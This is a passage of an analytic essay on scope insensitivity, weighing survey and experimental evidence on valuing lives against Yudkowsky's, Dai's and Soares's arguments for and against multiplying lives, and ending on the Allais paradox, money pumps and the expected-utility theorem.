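His description fits the second study better. In that study, 162 students decided whether to send a plane with equipment that could keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. The plane would meet 45% of the need for clean water in a small camp and 2% in a large one. Students would send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. The researchers had already excluded the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp.

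Students weren't especially reluctant to send the plane to large camps that had received almost no other help. They should have been if they preferred small camps for good practical reasons, such as a fear that handing out scarce water in a huge, desperate crowd might start a riot or that disease might spread faster there.

In the third study, on medical research, 165 students each set the minimum number of lives that a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same minimum for every disease, and their median was 100. Some students in the larger group may have reasoned that a good treatment for a common disease ought to save more people. That is a sensible way to judge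 a treatment, but a bad way to decide whether saving 9,000 lives is worth $10 million.

Unlike the people in the bird survey, these students gave different answers about the same number of lives because they considered how many others were in danger.

Yudkowsky also cites the paper as evidence that people perceive deaths on a logarithmic scale, but none of its three studies measured this. The closest evidence in the paper is a summary of earlier experiments on wars, in which the perceived size of a death toll grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as bad. When the researchers expressed the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size was almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

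### One sick child or eight

In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment that he calls the worst case of scope insensitivity he had ever heard of. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either eight sick children or one child from the group. The total sum needed was the same in both cases, but people offered much more for the one child. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain can't multiply by eight and get a larger quantity than it started with.

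Kogut and Ritov's *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (2005) varied both the number of children and what people knew about them. According to the average offers in The Decision Lab's *Identifying a single victim can increase willingness to donate*, people who saw each child's age, name and photograph offered 93% more for the single child than for the group of eight. Those who knew only ages and names offered 64% more for the single child, but those who knew only ages offered 44% less. That means they offered 1.8 times as much for eight children as for one, an elasticity of 0.28, which is similar to the results of the payment surveys.

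The striking result depends on the identifiable victim effect, people's greater willingness to help someone whose name or face they know. Kogut and Ritov's *The "Identified Victim" Effect* argued that this effect is largely restricted to single victims. Slovic took the title of *If I Look At The Mass* from Mother Teresa, who said that she would never act if she looked at the mass, but would if she looked at the one.

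This explanation has not held up well. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, published in 2024, reports a close replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online. They were no more willing to contribute to an identified child than to an unidentified one. The interaction between the number of children and the identifying details accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers in the original experiment (with an interval from 1% to 15%) and none in the replication. The participants did favour members of their own group, so they were not answering at random. Online American participants may differ from the original Israeli ones, but a sample this large should have been enough to detect an effect of the original size.

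*Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports three experiments on allocating vaccines. In two of them, identifying a single recipient either made no difference or made people less willing to help, apparently because they resented the emotional pressure. Identifying the members of a group increased willingness to help more consistently, the opposite of what Kogut and Ritov had found.

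The best-known experiment on identifiable victims did not replicate either. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more money to help one named girl in Mali than to help millions of hungry people described by statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman found no such difference when they repeated the comparison in 2023.

Culture may also affect how people respond to the number of lives at stake. *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* (Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll, 2015) found that people with collectivist values, among both Bedouin and Western Israelis, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. Giving equal amounts doesn't favour the single child, but it is still completely insensitive to number.

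*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes between concern that levels off as the number of victims grows and concern that falls. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) still maintains that people value a life less when it is one of many in danger. Many kinds of experiment support the claim that concern levels off, but the evidence that it falls comes largely from single-victim studies such as Kogut and Ritov's. This makes falling concern, which Yudkowsky considers the worst case, one of the least well supported.

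### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why numbers have so little effect, and these make different predictions.

| Explanation | What drives the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation by prototype | A mental image of one typical victim | Number has little effect unless something draws attention to it, and then it adds to the feeling instead of multiplying it |
| Warm glow | The satisfaction of having done one's part | The pattern weakens when people give nothing of their own |
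| Logarithmic perception | The ratio between two numbers | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and the last lives saved count most |
| Proportions | The share of those in danger who can be saved | Saving the same number seems better when fewer people are at risk |
| Limited budgets | What people can afford | Payments level off only when they become large |

Limited budgets explain very little of this scope insensitivity. Few households in Herrin would have struggled to pay $44 a year, and the students who rated aid for refugees weren't spending their own money.

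Kahneman and Knetsch proposed the warm glow explanation under the name "purchase of moral satisfaction". Carson objects that economists have no reason to care why people would pay, as long as they really would. He adds that the theory came from research on voluntary gifts and does not imply that people get the same satisfaction from paying taxes. The Herrin survey was about a compulsory water bill, and the refugee studies involved no personal payment, yet in both the numbers still had less effect than they should have. Baron and Greene's results were also generally inconsistent with both warm glow and budget limits.

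Baron and Greene prefer the explanation that people think more about the type of good than about its quantity. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997), Baron similarly argues that people often judge how important something is while ignoring how much of it is on offer. Someone asked about saving lives would think "lives are very important" and choose a large sum, whether the programme saved 100 people or 1,000.

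This is close to valuation by prototype, which Kahneman and colleagues support with evidence from outside charity. People who had watched unpleasant films or held a hand in cold water judged the experience by a typical moment and mostly neglected how long it had lasted. Moral satisfaction can't explain this, since they weren't giving anything to anyone. The result is good evidence that people judge many things by a typical example, though it doesn't rule out that warm glow also influences people when they give. In a reply on *Scope Insensitivity*, a commenter suggests that both probably affect giving.

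The second refugee study helps to distinguish sensitivity to proportions from logarithmic perception. Some of the small camps already had half the clean water they needed, so the plane would reduce the unmet need from 50% to 5%. In others it would reduce the unmet need from 95% to 50%. Both changes help the same proportion of the camp, but on a logarithmic scale the first is a tenfold reduction and the second is less than a halving, so the first should seem far more valuable. Across small and large camps together, students rated the help higher when camps already had more of the water they needed, but only by 5.73 to 5.27 on a scale from 0 to 8, and they were about equally likely to send the plane in either case. The size of the camp mattered much more, with ratings of 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. This pattern fits proportions better than logarithms, although ratings near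 the top of a scale have little room to rise.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) reached a similar conclusion when they tested four possible causes of people's greater willingness to help identifiable victims. They concluded that the most important was that rescuers can usually save a high proportion of the identifiable people in danger. A child trapped in a well, for example, is the entire group at risk. But proportion can't explain why people preferred helping one sick child to helping eight, because the treatment would have saved everyone in either case. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov attribute that preference to the stronger emotions that a single identified victim evokes.

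The psychologist Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, proposes another explanation: people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most deadly events kill very few people, so a toll of 20 exceeds many more familiar tolls than a toll of 2 does, while a toll of 200,000 exceeds hardly any more than a toll of 20,000. If he is right, sensitivity should vary between countries depending on the disasters their people are used to, which a fixed logarithmic scale would not predict.

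### When people see the options together

Most of these experiments show people one number at a time, or make the numbers hard to compare. If people still undervalued the larger number after seeing both, that would suggest they think the extra lives matter less, whereas changing their minds would make their original answers look more like mistakes.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked their 165 students to do a second task. The students had to rank three treatments, this time with the results of all three in front of them:

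- the first would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people a disease killed each year;
- the second would save 15,000 of 160,000;
- the third would save 20,000 of 290,000.

More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. Most of the same students had just set higher minimums for the more common diseases.

Direct comparison did not remove the preference for small camps in the first refugee study, however. When the researchers asked whether it was better to save 4,500 people in the smaller camp or the larger one, 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. But both programmes save the same number of people. In the ranking task, putting proportion first would have meant saving 10,000 people instead of 20,000, and few students were willing to do that. They may use proportion to break ties.

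In *The singularity effect*, which used real contributions, Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to one identified victim than to a group when they considered each separately, but preferred to help the group when they had to choose between the two.

The Herrin survey shows a milder version of the same change. Different people valued sets A and B, and the elasticity between the sets is 0.33 to 0.36, whether one compares their smallest, middle or largest reductions. But each person valued all three reductions within a set, and the elasticity from the smallest to the largest is 0.52 in set A and 0.82 in set B, so people responded much more to quantities they could compare.

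Some of that response was to how a reduction ranked among the options, not to its size. People offered $23.73 to prevent 1.33 deaths per 100,000 when this was the largest of the three reductions they valued, while others offered $15.23 to prevent 2.43 deaths when this was the smallest of their three. Carson and Mitchell interpret these answers as strategic, since the town could install only one filter system and people had a reason to exaggerate their support for the one they wanted. People may also have judged each reduction as large or small compared with the other two.

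Small and her colleagues also found that more reflection does not always lead people to give more. They told some people about the tendency to favour identifiable victims before asking them to give, and these people gave less to the girl but no more to the millions. The basic effect later failed to replicate, so this result should also be treated with caution.

Ranking 20,000 lives above 10,000 also doesn't show that a student values them twice as much. Kahneman and Ritov tested how people combine quantity with feeling. Each message described the decline of a species, ranging from popular animals such as dolphins to much less appealing ones, and stated how far the population had fallen. People then decided how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund to divert to that species. They diverted more for popular animals and for steeper declines, but a steeper decline added about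 the same amount whether or not the animal was popular. If people had multiplied, it would have added more for the animals they valued more.

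## From a finding about judgement to a rule about value

An experiment can show that people add quantity to feeling when they could have multiplied the two. Showing that they ought to have multiplied takes a further argument. Yudkowsky gave his in two essays eight months apart. *Scope Insensitivity* has the surveys and a one-sentence moral, and *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* has most of the reasoning. He never numbered his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

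1. People's valuations barely respond to the number of lives at stake.
2. This is because a valuation comes from a mental image of a single victim. The image is the same however many victims there are, so it does not track what matters.
3. The worth of saving one life does not depend on how many other lives there are.
4. Therefore the value of saving lives is proportional to their number.
5. Therefore, when lives are at stake, people should follow the number and not the feeling.

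If every life adds the same value, however many others there are, then *v*(*n*), the value of saving *n* lives, is proportional to *n*. This is because *v*(*n* + 1) − *v*(*n*) = *v*(1) for every *n*, and counting up from zero gives *v*(*n*) = *n* × *v*(1). Yudkowsky's version is "3 = 1 + 1 + 1", which he says stays true no matter how many billions of other people are doing better or worse. Adding another life gives 4 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which he calls aggregation.

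This derivation does not depend on the psychological findings about birds and mental images. Someone who rejected them all could still accept that each life's worth is independent of the others, and would then have to accept proportionality too. The experiments only weaken an objection to proportionality. Most people feel that saving 200,000 lives is not a hundred times as important as saving 2,000, and a philosopher might take that feeling as evidence that value levels off. If the feeling comes from picturing a single victim, it is poor evidence about value.

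In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky writes that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. The areas are actually in the western United States, as he had correctly written in *Scope Insensitivity*. Kahneman's survey asked about lakes in Ontario, and the earlier essay reports both results in the same sentence. Yudkowsky was probably writing from memory, since the later essay opens with a complaint that he still had no internet access. The error doesn't affect the argument.

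### What a flat answer measures

A person's willingness to pay depends on what they can afford and what they take their own share to be. A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity* imagines spending $100 to save ten swans. At that rate, saving a hundred swans would take $1,000 and saving 100,000 would take $1 million, which the commenter does not have. Spending the first $100 means giving up a night out, but spending $10,000 means giving up a car or a year's rent. For two million swans, the commenter would instead ask how much would be enough if a tenth of the population gave the same amount, and settles on $50.

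If each person in a country of 300 million gave $5, they would raise $1.5 billion. For 2 million swans, that is $750 a swan, compared with $10 a swan for the original ten. So a person can offer less money for a larger problem while placing a higher value on each swan.

It is less clear how much of the evidence this explains. Limited income explains why nobody offered $8,000 for the ducks, but not why the people asked about 200,000 of them didn't offer $160. The fair-share explanation accounts for this better. Everyone would have paid for the nets through higher prices, and the nets cost the same in every version of the survey, so someone offering a fair share of that cost would give the same answer in each version. But neither explanation works for the studies of aid to Rwandan refugees, which involved no payment.

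It's also hard to say that any one person in the bird survey made a mistake. Each person saw only one number, and $80 is a reasonable answer to any of the three versions. The inconsistency is between different groups of people. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the people who saw 2,000 would probably have given a similar answer if they had seen only 200,000 instead. But they might not have stood by both answers after seeing them together.

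### Whether the mental image is to blame

The social psychologist Daryl Cameron disputes the usual account of the cause. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Research* quotes him calling the loss of compassion for large groups "an active process" that ends in a choice not to feel. In the work Faunalytics (2015) describes, people who deliberately regulated their emotions felt less for eight victims than for one. On this account, people can feel compassion for groups but suppress it because they expect it to overwhelm them.

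The finding that compassion falls as the number of victims rises has replicated poorly elsewhere, so Cameron's result calls for some caution. Even if he is right, that hardly weakens Yudkowsky's argument. A feeling that people suppress to cope reflects their own limits, and is no better a guide to the value of eight lives than a fixed mental image is. The practical lesson would differ, though, because Cameron hopes people can decide to feel more, while Yudkowsky has largely given up on the feeling.

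A more serious difficulty is that the image, if it explains the answers at all, explains every one of them. The picture of one exhausted bird produced the $88 for 200,000 birds, and it produced the $80 for 2,000 as well. If a poor cause discredits one answer, it discredits the other equally, and then there is no trustworthy price per bird to multiply. The survey's three averages give three different prices:

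| Answer taken as correct | Price per bird | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for 2,000 | 4 cents | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| $78 for 20,000 | 0.39 cents | $7.80 | $78 | $780 |
| $88 for 200,000 | 0.044 cents | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 |

In every row, the payment is exactly proportional to the number of birds. Someone who trusts the answer about 2,000 birds should pay $8,000 for 200,000, and someone who trusts the answer about 200,000 should pay 88 cents for 2,000. For all 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway, the first person should pay $340,000 and the second $3,740. Proportionality determines the ratios between the payments but not their level, and nothing in the survey favours one row over another.

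### Shut up and divide

In *Shut Up and Divide?* (2010), Wei Dai, a cryptographer and early LessWrong contributor, wondered why other readers of the site were so absorbed by the case of Amanda Knox when he was not. An Italian court had convicted Knox, an American student, of murder. Dai concluded that he had seen the same inconsistency as Yudkowsky and resolved it the other way. Yudkowsky had multiplied his concern for one person by the size of the population, whereas Dai had started from his limited concern for humanity as a whole and decided that it would be crazy to care much about a random individual.

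Someone might give $80 to help one stranger and $800 to help all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the $80 by 8 billion gives $640 billion for helping everyone, while dividing the $800 by 8 billion gives a ten-millionth of a dollar for helping one stranger. Dai asks on what principle people could choose between these two valuations, or whether they should keep their scope insensitivity, as they keep their capacity for boredom.

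He raised the question again in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (Wei Dai, 2022), where he suggests that it also counts against the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child argument. Singer argues that anyone who would wade into a pond to save a child should be as ready to help children far away. Dai does not consider his objection decisive and says he is still very uncertain about morality. The post drew several replies in the comments.

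One commenter argues that people should trust their small-scale feelings because those feelings evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, about the size at which concern stops keeping pace with numbers. Another answers that a taste for sugar also evolved in different conditions, and nobody thinks people should therefore drink as much corn syrup as they can. Dai adds that early humans also evolved to care much less about neighbouring tribes, whom they sometimes raided. The first commenter doesn't explain why people should scale up their compassion for insiders but not their indifference to outsiders.

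A better reply appeals to what people want to want. One commenter admits to mostly not wanting to help strangers, but wishes they wanted to more and notices no matching wish to care less. This breaks the symmetry for anyone who feels the same way. It doesn't work against someone content with their indifference, and the commenter concedes that it makes the case for effective altruism harder to present honestly.

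Another commenter argues from friendship that indifference to strangers is mostly ignorance. The better people know someone, the more reasons they see to wish that person well, and those reasons seem to lie in the person and to have been there all along. Dai finds this psychologically implausible, since fathers care more about their own children, even ones they have never seen, than about other people's, and couples who know each other thoroughly can stop caring. His examples are good evidence about what causes affection but weaker evidence against the commenter's argument, which is about what people discover to be valuable once they pay attention, for whatever reason.

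Dai also proposed a test in which a hundred random people are offered a machine that could make them care far more about humanity, make them care far less about strangers they meet, or leave them unchanged. He asked whether most would choose to care more. His opponent expected most to choose no change and almost nobody to choose caring less. Both were guessing, but the opponent's guess is plausible, and if it is right, few people fully endorse either correction.

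Multiplying and dividing rank rescues in the same order, however. Someone who divides still thinks that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as good as saving 2,000, and will still send a spare $80 wherever it saves the most. The two corrections differ over how much strangers matter compared with everything else a person cares about, such as their friends or their rent. Dai's objection therefore doesn't affect Yudkowsky's advice about choosing between charities, but it greatly weakens any argument that infers how much people must give from what they would do for one child or one bird.

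### Whether one life's worth depends on the others

The argument depends mostly on independence, which yields proportionality on its own. Yudkowsky readily admits that he is relying on intuition, because he thinks there is nothing else to argue from. He describes morality as a project of using general and particular intuitions to correct each other. He writes that without any intuitions a person would be left with a rock, and that with only the particular ones they would be a caveperson running in circles.

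He also separates questions about goals from questions about how to reach them, and thinks psychology has discredited people's intuitions mainly about how to reach them. This distinction works well when people agree on the goal. Most of the students who had set higher minimums for more common diseases ranked treatments by lives saved once they saw the totals side by side, so their first answers seem to have been a poor way to pursue a goal they already had. But experiments on how people pursue goals cannot establish how much better it is to save 200,000 people than 2,000, because that is a question about the goals themselves.

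His direct argument for independence starts from the study in which people offered more to help one sick child than eight. If this revealed a moral truth, that each child's good fortune reduces the value of the others', it would also apply to the more than a billion other children who already exist. He asks why 1,329,342,410 happy children would then be much better than 1,329,342,409, but 1,329,342,417 somewhat worse than 1,329,342,410.

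This refutes the idea that eight lives are worth less than one, which hardly anybody believes on reflection, but it does not refute the square-root rule, under which saving 100 people is worth 10 times as much as saving one, and saving 200 is worth about 14.1 times as much.

The difficulty with the square-root rule is deciding what to take the square root of. One candidate is the number of people alive, but with 8 billion people in the world, the curve is almost straight over the range of any ordinary rescue. The 200,000th person saved would be worth only about 0.001% less than the first, so the rule could not justify anything like the flat answers in the surveys.

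The other candidate is the number of people that one particular rescuer has saved. This does give a strong curve, but it makes the total value depend on how the rescues are divided among rescuers. If Ann and Bob save 100 people each, their rescues are worth 10 + 10 = 20. If Ann saves the same 200 people alone, the rescue is worth 14.1. The same people survive in both cases, so the difference can't be value to them. It can only be something about Ann, such as her satisfaction or her record. Caring about that may not be wrong, but it is no longer a view about what the lives are worth.

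Yudkowsky also makes an argument that requires a weaker assumption than independence. Someone with $100 could spend $20 on each of five efforts that each save 5,000 lives, for a total of 25,000, or spend all of it on one effort that saves 50,000. A person who would pay the same to save 5,000 lives as to save 50,000 will divide the money badly. He says the same is true if different people make the choices.

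The argument can go further than he takes it. Suppose a donor has a fixed budget and many small projects to choose from, and wants only to save as many lives in total as possible. The best method is to fund the projects with the lowest cost per life saved until the money runs out. If the last life saved costs *c*, the donor should fund a project that saves *n* people whenever it costs less than *c* × *n*, so the most the donor should pay for a project is proportional to the number of people it saves. A donor who values the total by its square root would follow the same rule, because saving more lives is still better.

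This is probably the best argument in either essay, and it explains why multiplying is such good advice for a charity or a health service. But it assumes that each project's results are certain, and proportional and square-root valuers disagree about gambles, as the choice between saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving 225 showed. It also covers only how to divide a budget, not how large the budget should be.

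Yudkowsky's illustrations also move between saving lives and adding them. He counts happy children and asks what happens "if you add another life". Many people would accept independence for rescues but deny that a larger population is better. *On 'On Caring'* expresses indifference between a world of 800 million people and one of 80 billion, if the people in them are equally happy. Someone can hold that view and still think that 200 people in a burning building matter a hundred times as much as two.

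### Boredom

Dai had challenged proportionality on other grounds in *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* (2009). Nobody would pay a hundred times as much to watch a film a hundred times as to watch it once, and few people would pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Dai asks what justifies treating boredom as a part of human nature worth protecting and scope insensitivity as an error to fix, as Yudkowsky does.

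He doubts that the brain is failing at arithmetic. People easily multiply by eight in other settings, and their concern is less than proportional even when the number is two, so he thinks insensitivity is more likely to be an adaptation, like boredom. That seems a fair point against Yudkowsky's description of a brain that can't multiply. But neither explanation, an adaptation or a poor mental image, shows whether insensitivity is a good guide to value.

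Dai then uses the comparison to test arguments for valuing lives proportionally. Anyone who makes such an argument, Dai says, should make sure that it doesn't also require them to watch a well-made film a hundred times. Some would say, for example, that strangers' lives are valuable because people feel good when they think about saving a stranger. But people also feel good when they watch the film, and they don't think that watching it has any value apart from the feeling.

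Independence passes the test. When one person watches a film a hundred times, each viewing makes the next less enjoyable, but a hundred rescues save a hundred different people, and the last wants to live as much as the first did. Yudkowsky had already limited his claim about adding harms to cases where the harms fall on different people, so it covers the strangers but not the film. The film analogy fits a rescuer's enjoyment much better than it fits the lives saved, because the enjoyment does wear off with repetition.

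Dai predicts that people who thought hard about this would choose to become less easily bored and more empathetic, but would stop well short of proportional concern. Someone whose concern became fully proportional might sacrifice everything else they valued for strangers who cared little about them in return. The worry is about how much one value should displace the others, and a person could share it while agreeing that each stranger counts equally.

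### Acting on numbers that nobody can feel

Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone's emotions to grow in proportion to the number of people helped. In *One Life Against the World*, he recalls leaving an anonymous blog comment that he later learned had changed somebody's whole life. His euphoria lasted into the night, and it frightened him that it felt as good as a major scientific insight. If helping one person already feels that good, helping many more can't feel much better.

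Yudkowsky's practical answer is *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009). "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings from helping, and a "utilon" is an imaginary unit of good done. He tells a new billionaire to buy fuzzies by anonymously giving $10,000 to a struggling woman about to drop out of college. For status, he suggests putting $100,000 into the most fashionable prize or charity and boasting about it for five years. The billionaire should then work out, as coldly as possible, which charity does the most expected good per dollar, and spend at least twenty times as much there as on fuzzies. Yudkowsky thinks a donor who seeks fuzzies, status and utilons from one gift will do badly at each.

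He applies this to himself. On a walk, he once noticed a car with its boot wide open and knocked on the door of the house to tell the owner. He might have done more good by spending that minute on work. He did what he calls a selfish good deed because small kindnesses restore his willpower and he suspects that his altruism would fade if he walked past people's problems.

The utilitarian writer Brian Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, treats the proposal as a concession to human nature. In theory utilitarians should maximise the expected value of every donation, but Tomasik suspects that this is too much to ask of people with finite empathy, down to their last cent. The essay is sensible advice for someone who already accepts the multiplication, but it gives no new reason to accept it. The twenty-to-one ratio is a judgement about what keeps a donor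 motivated, with no calculation behind it.

*On Caring* (2014), by Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, became the best-known statement of the same attitude. Soares says he would feel much the same whether he heard that the star Sirius was as big as a million Earths or a billion. He says his "care-o-meter" was built for about 150 people and cannot go up by a factor of a billion. He compares caring to courage. Brave people act well while afraid, and he thinks the great altruists have learned not to trust the meter and do not necessarily feel more than other people do.

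His main example returns to oiled birds. Daniel, a student, imagines finding one on a beach after the Deepwater Horizon spill. He would spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to do so. Thousands upon thousands of birds need washing, so he multiplies, and realises with horror that he cares about them to the extent of at least two months' hard work or $50,000. (At $3 each that is about 16,700 birds, or 830 hours of washing, which fits into two months only at nearly 14 hours a day.)

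The calculation has the same gap as the bird survey. Daniel can pay the first $3 by skipping a coffee, but he might need his rent money to pay the last $3, so being willing to pay $3 once does not show that he would, or should, pay it 16,700 times. The result also depends on Soares's choice to start with a single bird. If Daniel had started with what he would give to clean up the whole spill and divided by the number of birds, he would have found that one bird was worth a fraction of a cent to him.

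Soares then has Daniel multiply for hunger, sickness, war and the future of humanity. Daniel finds that he cannot spare even the original $3 for a bird, let alone $50,000, because the money would do more good elsewhere. He ends up giving the birds nothing, as he might have done before he started, but for a different reason. The objection about Daniel's budget does not undermine this part of the essay, because Soares uses the numbers here to compare causes, not to decide how much Daniel should give.

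*On 'On Caring'* is a friendly reply by a reader who finds the essay moving but doesn't share its intuitions. The writer cares about doing good mainly because fixing broken systems is appealing, and sees no reason to put it above learning mathematics or writing novels, either of which could also occupy a lifetime. The writer admits that giving only now and then may be inconsistent, but finds it hard to set priorities among several goals that all seem worth having for their own sake. Multiplication can't set those priorities, because it compares amounts of one good and the writer is choosing between several.

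Yudkowsky observes in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that people often say no amount of money is worth a human life, and then drive an extra mile to save $10. He takes this to show that they do trade money against life but dislike admitting it. In *The value of a life*, Soares makes the trade easier to accept by distinguishing a life's price from its value. He imagines villagers who can save one another by producing gold, and who sometimes go to the cinema because better morale keeps up their output. To save as many people as possible, they have to trade one life against about two thousand hours of films. That is the price of a life in the village, set by how much gold the villagers can produce, but Soares insists that a life is worth far more than the films. Daniel could likewise say that his bird is worth much more than $3, but that he still shouldn't spend the $3 on it when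 so many people are sick and hungry.

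## Multiplying lives by probabilities

Daniel could be sure that every $3 would get a bird washed. Most rescues are less certain, so anyone comparing them also has to decide how much a chance of saving people is worth. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Circular Altruism*, which he kept in *Feeling Moral*, where people are dying and there are only enough resources for one of two plans. One plan saves 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 people and a 10% chance of saving nobody.

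He writes that most people choose the certain rescue, and that this is foolish because 90% of 500 is 450. He then describes the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. He says most people now choose the gamble.

Yudkowsky cites no study for either majority, but the reversal closely resembles a famous result. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people about a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of these, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% took the gamble.

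In that experiment both programmes save 200 people on average, so multiplication favours neither. The result is good evidence that wording changes people's choices, but it doesn't show how many people would give up 50 expected lives for certainty. Also, Yudkowsky's two descriptions match only if exactly 500 people are in danger, and the rescue version doesn't state that.

Once that is clear, anyone whose choice changes with the description is being inconsistent, because the same people live and die with the same probabilities in both. But they could fix this by choosing the certain rescue both times. To show that they should choose the gamble, Yudkowsky needs the premise, which he puts in brackets, that lives saved do not diminish in marginal utility. He didn't defend it until six days later, in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*.

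### The Allais paradox and money pumps

Yudkowsky had just spent several posts arguing that people should multiply by probability. They concern a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The version that Read the Sequences reproduces uses amounts that Yudkowsky chose to make the arithmetic easier:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| With a sure prize | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
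| Without a sure prize | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

Most people choose A when it is certain and B when it isn't. No utility function *U* fits both choices. If *U*($0) = 0, choosing the sure $24,000 means that

*U*($24,000) > 33/34 × *U*($27,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × *U*($24,000) > 0.33 × *U*($27,000),

so the same person should choose A in the bottom row too. This is true however little the extra $3,000 is worth to them.

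The bottom row is the top row with a 34% chance of getting to play. According to the *independence axiom*, adding the same chance of the same other outcome to both options should not change which is better. People who choose A and then B violate this axiom.

Yudkowsky argues that people should obey the axiom because violating it makes a person a "money pump", someone who willingly pays for a series of trades that leaves them no better off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for an assistant professorship at $6,000. Anyone with circular preferences will keep paying for exchanges until they are back at the original contract.

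The money pump for the Allais choices uses a switch that starts at A. At noon Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the player gets whatever the switch is set to five minutes later. Before noon, the player faces the choice in the bottom row and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 34 or less, A has become a certain $24,000, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. If it shows more than 34, the player has lost a penny and wins nothing. Either way, the player would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

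In *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky asks readers to replace $24,000 with 24,000 lives and consider whether they would sacrifice one life to move the switch and another to move it back. He also quotes an interview with a gambler who preferred one bet but put a higher price on another. The gambler admitted that this showed "my reasoning process isn't so good", but had no qualms about it. The researcher then demonstrated a money pump. He sold the gambler the higher-priced bet for 550 points, exchanged it for the preferred one, and bought that back for 401. The gambler lost 149 points and laughed it off.

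A player who plans ahead can avoid the pump by leaving the switch at B after the roll, or by foreseeing that they will want to switch back and not paying the first penny. Either way, they must act against what they prefer, whether before noon or after it. The pump shows that the two preferences conflict, but its force as an argument depends mostly on assuming that the player makes each trade without planning ahead.

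Allais rejected the axiom. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais proposed the problem as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not as a finding about how people actually choose. Yudkowsky thinks Allais trusted his intuitions too much, but the majority's choices cannot show which of them is right.

Yudkowsky wrote *Allais Malaise* to correct readers who thought he was saying that everyone should maximise their expected winnings. Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation and has little use for another $3,000 should choose A in both rows, and a millionaire should choose B in both. Only choosing A in one row and B in the other is incoherent. Both consistent choices can be right because, as he writes, "Expected utility is not expected dollars." He doesn't mention here that expected utility is not expected lives either.

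### What the theorem requires

The theorem behind these arguments comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
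- *Independence*: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when the remaining probability gives Z in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery they prefer. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

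None of the axioms is about lives, so someone can satisfy them all by maximising the expected cube root of the number of people saved. That person chooses the certain rescue, worth ∛400 = 7.37, over the gamble, worth 0.9 × ∛500 = 7.14. Someone who uses the square root narrowly prefers the gamble, by 20.12 to 20. The two options are equally good when the exponent is about 0.47.

The cube-root valuer has to choose the certain rescue in both descriptions, since "100 people die" and "400 people live" are the same outcome. Like the square-root valuer, they also have to say why the root applies to these 500 people and not to everyone alive. That may be hard to explain, but they aren't incoherent if they can't explain it.

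Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that even this overstates what has been proved. Many writers on AI safety have claimed there is a theorem showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on assumptions that a person can reject.

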